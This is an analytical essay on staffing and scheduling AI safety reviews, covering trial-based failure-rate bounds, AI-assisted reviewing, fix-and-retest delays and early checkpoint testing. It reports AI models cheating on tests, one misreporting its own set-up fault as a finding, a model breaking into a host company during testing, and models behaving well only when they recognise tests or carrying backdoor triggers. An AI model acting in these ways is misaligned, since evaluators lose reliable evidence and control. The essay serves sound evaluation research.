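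Experts can become the bottleneck when computers find possible problems faster than people can check them, as has already happened in software security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the use of an AI model to look for flaws in important software. By May, the model had flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source projects, counting only those flaws it rated high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, had carefully assessed 1,752 of them, or 28%. Anthropic says progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, report and repair flaws, and some of the software's maintainers have asked the company to slow down.

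A model review could have the same problem. Suppose five biologists are qualified to judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, and each answer takes one of them two hours to assess. Together they can assess 400 answers in four weeks. If more computing power produces 4,000 worrying answers, they need 40 weeks to assess them all. They could assess a random 400 and estimate how many of the rest are dangerous, but the worst answer would probably be among the 3,600 they skipped.

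More reviewers can't help with a follow-up test until someone has seen the result that shows it is needed. Apollo Research faced this kind of delay when it judged that it needed new experiments on Claude Opus 4.6. An unexpected result can also interrupt tests that are already running. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. After a breach like that, testers have to stop every run that uses the same faulty set-up, even if there are a thousand, until they have found and fixed the flaw.

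### What more trials can show

Computing power is most useful for tests that a computer can both run and mark. Suppose that a model goes through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn). So pn is about −ln 0.05, which is 3.0, and the upper bound is

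p ≈ 3/n

If the model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is one in 1,000, and 3 million such trials lower the bound to one in a million. If people send the model ten million requests a day of the kind tested, the first bound allows up to 10,000 failures a day and the second allows up to ten.

The trials can run in parallel, so a thousand times as many computers can do a thousand times as many trials in the same period. The total computing power needed also depends on the length of each trial. If each trial is a short question that uses 10,000 tokens, 3 million trials use 30 billion tokens, about two and a half times the maximum for METR's 385 runs on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If each trial is a long task with METR's budget of 32 million tokens, 3 million trials could use 96 trillion. Testers may be able to run only a few thousand long tasks, so their bound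 will be much weaker for these tasks, which also give an AI agent the most opportunity to do damage.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real requests are of an unusual kind, such as very long conversations in a rare language, and the model fails on 10% of them. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 1,000. If the trials include no such requests, the model could pass all 3 million, and the testers would report a bound a thousand times lower than the true rate.

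Repetition causes a similar error. A tester could reach 3 million trials by running 300 prompts 10,000 times each. If the prompt almost entirely determines whether the model fails, these runs provide only about as much evidence as 300 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is only one in 100.

Attackers are a harder problem because they look for failures on purpose. A model might have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, and random questions would almost never contain the trigger. Charnock and colleagues note that sampling a model's outputs can't efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs and has been unreliable at finding backdoors. Evaluators with full access to the model's internal workings have more ways to look for backdoors, but they need scarcer skills.

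The bound can also fail if the model behaves well whenever it notices that it is being tested. Let q be the share of tests that it recognises. Only the other (1 − q)n trials provide evidence about how it behaves in real use, so the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/((1 − q)n)

If the model recognises 99.9% of 3 million tests, only 3,000 of them are informative and the bound goes back up to one in 1,000. If it recognises every test, a clean record is no evidence about how it behaves in real use. More trials of the same kind won't reveal q. Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

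### AI systems as reviewers

If qualified people are scarce, developers and evaluators could use AI systems to do some of the reviewing. The strongest results so far come from work where a simple program can check every step. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to require years of expert effort. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

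Mathematics provides an even clearer example of AI fitting years of work into weeks. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard started a multi-year community effort to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude produced a complete one in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody has to read all those lines to trust the proof, because a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, even if the author is unreliable.

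However, the checker confirms only the statement someone wrote down. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the library proofs apply to 239 specified entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a simplified model of a computer. Within those limits, the proofs rule out crashes and certain memory errors, but they don't show that the software does what its users want.

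Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has therefore moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove and what to assume. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that these decisions still need care, but the MAX case supports their point. Proving that MCAS met its specification would not have helped if the specification had included Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds.

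There is a limit to how much mathematical proofs can shorten an AI model's review, because nobody knows how to write "this model will not help anyone make a biological weapon" as a statement about the model's internal numbers. Proofs look more promising for the ordinary software around a model, such as the barriers that keep an agent inside its test environment.

AI can also search for flaws without proving anything. Of the severe-looking flaws that people had assessed in Project Glasswing, 90.6% were real, and 62.4% were real and as serious as the model had suggested. That is a good record for a search of more than 1,000 software projects, but people still had to sort the serious flaws from the rest. Anthropic (2026) also lowered some of its published totals in November, after finding that many of the reported flaws duplicated its other findings. Anyone who judged the depth of the search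 by the number of reports would have overestimated it.

Models do worse when the work requires judgement. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. The two best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch has for its own employees. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Epoch removed one basic chart-making task from the test because a model could usually do it acceptably in one try.

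One of the mistakes would be particularly damaging in a safety review. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models instead of a fault in its own set-up. A reviewer who made the same mistake could report that a dangerous model was incapable.

The following month, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard. On research tasks, they tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. These are serious weaknesses in a reviewer, since a flaw like the one in MCAS can look unimportant at first. But Epoch's tasks aren't safety reviews, and models are improving quickly, so this evidence is more useful for planning a review now than for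 predicting what AI reviewers will be able to do in a few years.

AI reviewers also might not do the work they report. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often enough on METR's tests to make its scores hard to interpret, and a model that cheats on a coding task might also cheat when checking 10,000 transcripts. A second AI system could check the first, but this helps less if the two share blind spots or each relies on the other to catch mistakes. To measure how much the AI reviewers miss, an evaluator could plant flaws for them to find, such as fake incidents among Anthropic's transcripts.

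AI assistance could still reduce the number of people a review needs. Suppose that AI can draft 70% of a 24,000-hour review, and that checking and correcting each draft takes a person 30% of the original time. People would then spend 5,040 hours on the drafts and 7,200 hours on the rest of the review, or 12,240 hours in total. Finishing in four weeks would take 77 people instead of 150. Even if the drafts needed no checking, the other 7,200 hours of work would require 45 people.

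The NRC already uses AI for some of the easier work. Its staff use Microsoft's Copilot Chat to look up precedents and compare documents, and the agency is testing another AI tool on an application for a uranium enrichment plant. These uses could save many hours without leaving safety judgements to a model.

### A four-week schedule with one flaw

Even if AI made reviewers' hours almost free, the reviewers would have to wait for the developer to fix what they found. Suppose that they have 20 working days and that the model has one serious flaw. These are invented figures for each step:

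- The first round of testing takes 500 person-days, which the reviewers can divide equally.
- Confirming the flaw takes two days.
- The developer takes F days to fix it.
- Automated tests of the fixed model take two days, whatever the number of reviewers.
- Writing up the result takes one day.

If the reviewers find the flaw at the end of the first round, the total in working days is

T = 500/N + F + 5

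where N is the number of reviewers. The table shows how many reviewers it takes to finish in 20 days.

| Days to fix the flaw | Days left for the first round | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 100 |
| 12 | 3 | 167 |
| 13 | 2 | 250 |
| 14 | 1 | 500 |
| 15 or more | None | No number is enough |

If the fix takes ten days instead of five, the evaluators can make up the time by doubling their team from 50 to 100. But if it takes 14 days instead of 13, they need 250 more people to make up that one day. Once the fix takes 15 days, it and the other fixed-length steps fill the whole schedule, so adding evaluators can't get the review done on time.

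How long a real fix takes depends on the flaw. Anthropic reports that severe bugs its model found in open-source software took an average of two weeks (about ten working days) to patch. At the time, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 severe bugs reported to them. Most of the others were still within the usual 90-day limit, and an average based on finished patches would leave out the slowest ones. Companies repairing their own code, as an AI developer would be, were faster. They used one of Anthropic's models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But these figures are for software patches, and retraining a model could take much more or less time. A developer might add a filter in a day, but removing a dangerous tendency from the model might take weeks of training and several attempts.

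The order of the tests also affects how long the review takes. Suppose 100 reviewers start with the most likely problems and find the flaw after one day instead of five. The developer can start the fix four days earlier, while the reviewers finish the first round. The review can then meet the 20-day limit with a 14-day fix, whereas meeting it would otherwise have required 500 people. The reviewers may have to repeat some of the tests they ran after finding the flaw, though, because the fix could change the results.

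Reviewers would have to restart any count of failure-free trials after the fix. Suppose the original version passed 3 million trials of some other behaviour. Those results may not hold for the retrained version, so its 3/n bound must come from new trials. Extra computing power can keep this retest to two days.

A second flaw that becomes visible only after the first is fixed adds another F + 4 days for confirmation, repair and retesting. If each fix takes five days, the evaluators then need 500 people instead of 50 to finish on time, and if each takes six days, no number of people is enough.

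### Starting before the final model exists

The strongest argument for a four-week review is that reviewers could do most of the work before the four weeks begin. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and Charnock and colleagues list checkpoint access as one kind of access that outside evaluators could have. With checkpoints, evaluators could debug their tests, train their staff and report flaws while the developer was still training the model. When the final version arrived, they could rerun the tests and concentrate on what had changed.

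Some evaluators want earlier testing for another reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues in a post quoted by Axios that a capable misaligned model could cause harm during training or a company's internal tests. A review that starts when the model is ready for customers would be too late to prevent that harm. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, agrees that earlier testing helps, but doubts that anyone can reliably contain a system much smarter than its testers.

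Reactor reviews already include some early work. Before TerraPower applied for the Kemmerer permit, NRC staff did a readiness assessment. According to King, they also wrote a safety evaluation of each technical report the company submitted and set limits or conditions on the report's use. During the main review, they checked that the application met those conditions or that the matter could wait for the operating licence.

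AI evaluators could copy this arrangement. They might examine a developer's monitoring system months before a release and accept it on condition that the final model's reasoning stays readable. In the last four weeks, they would only need to check that condition and look for changes to the monitoring system. The NRC also plans to draft its safety evaluations earlier in each review, which should reveal disagreements sooner.

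Starting early would make the review much easier to staff. Suppose that evaluators do 80% of a 24,000-hour review during the ten months before the final model arrives. At 150 hours a month each, that takes about 13 full-time people. The remaining 4,800 hours would take 30 people four weeks, which AISI could plausibly staff. But the whole review would still take about 11 months, with only the final stage done in four weeks.

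The plan also depends on the checkpoints being similar to the final model. Late training can add new abilities or change how a model behaves when nothing in its input suggests it is being monitored. Evaluators who relied on an early checkpoint could miss the most dangerous changes, as FAA engineers did with MCAS.

### Waits that an early start cannot remove

The best argument for a minimum review time is that some evidence takes time to appear. Suppose evaluators want to know whether three months of talking to a chatbot makes people dependent on it. They can recruit 10,000 volunteers instead of 100 and get a more precise answer, but each volunteer still has to use the chatbot for three months. They could start sooner with an earlier checkpoint, but those results may no longer apply if the developer changes the model's personality in its last week of training.

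The same is true of an AI agent that a company plans to leave running for a month. Evaluators can run a thousand copies for a day, which might reveal many common failures, but they won't see mistakes that build up over several weeks. They could speed up a simulated workplace so that a month passes in a day, but that works only if the simulation is realistic and the agent doesn't notice that it's in one.

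Supporters of short reviews could reply that few questions need this much time, and that a developer can release a model gradually while the slower studies continue. That is reasonable when harms appear slowly and the developer can reverse them. It is much less reassuring when a model might escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon, because withdrawing the model afterwards might not undo the damage.

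The case for four weeks is therefore strongest when a model closely resembles one the evaluators know well, their tests are ready and they find no serious problems. They can't know at the start whether they will find a serious problem, so a fixed end date is risky even for a familiar model. A deadline for each review round would be safer. Evaluators might get 20 working days for the first round and five more after each fix, with no limit on the number of fixes. Developers would know how long each round could take, and evaluators would never have to approve a fix they hadn't tested.
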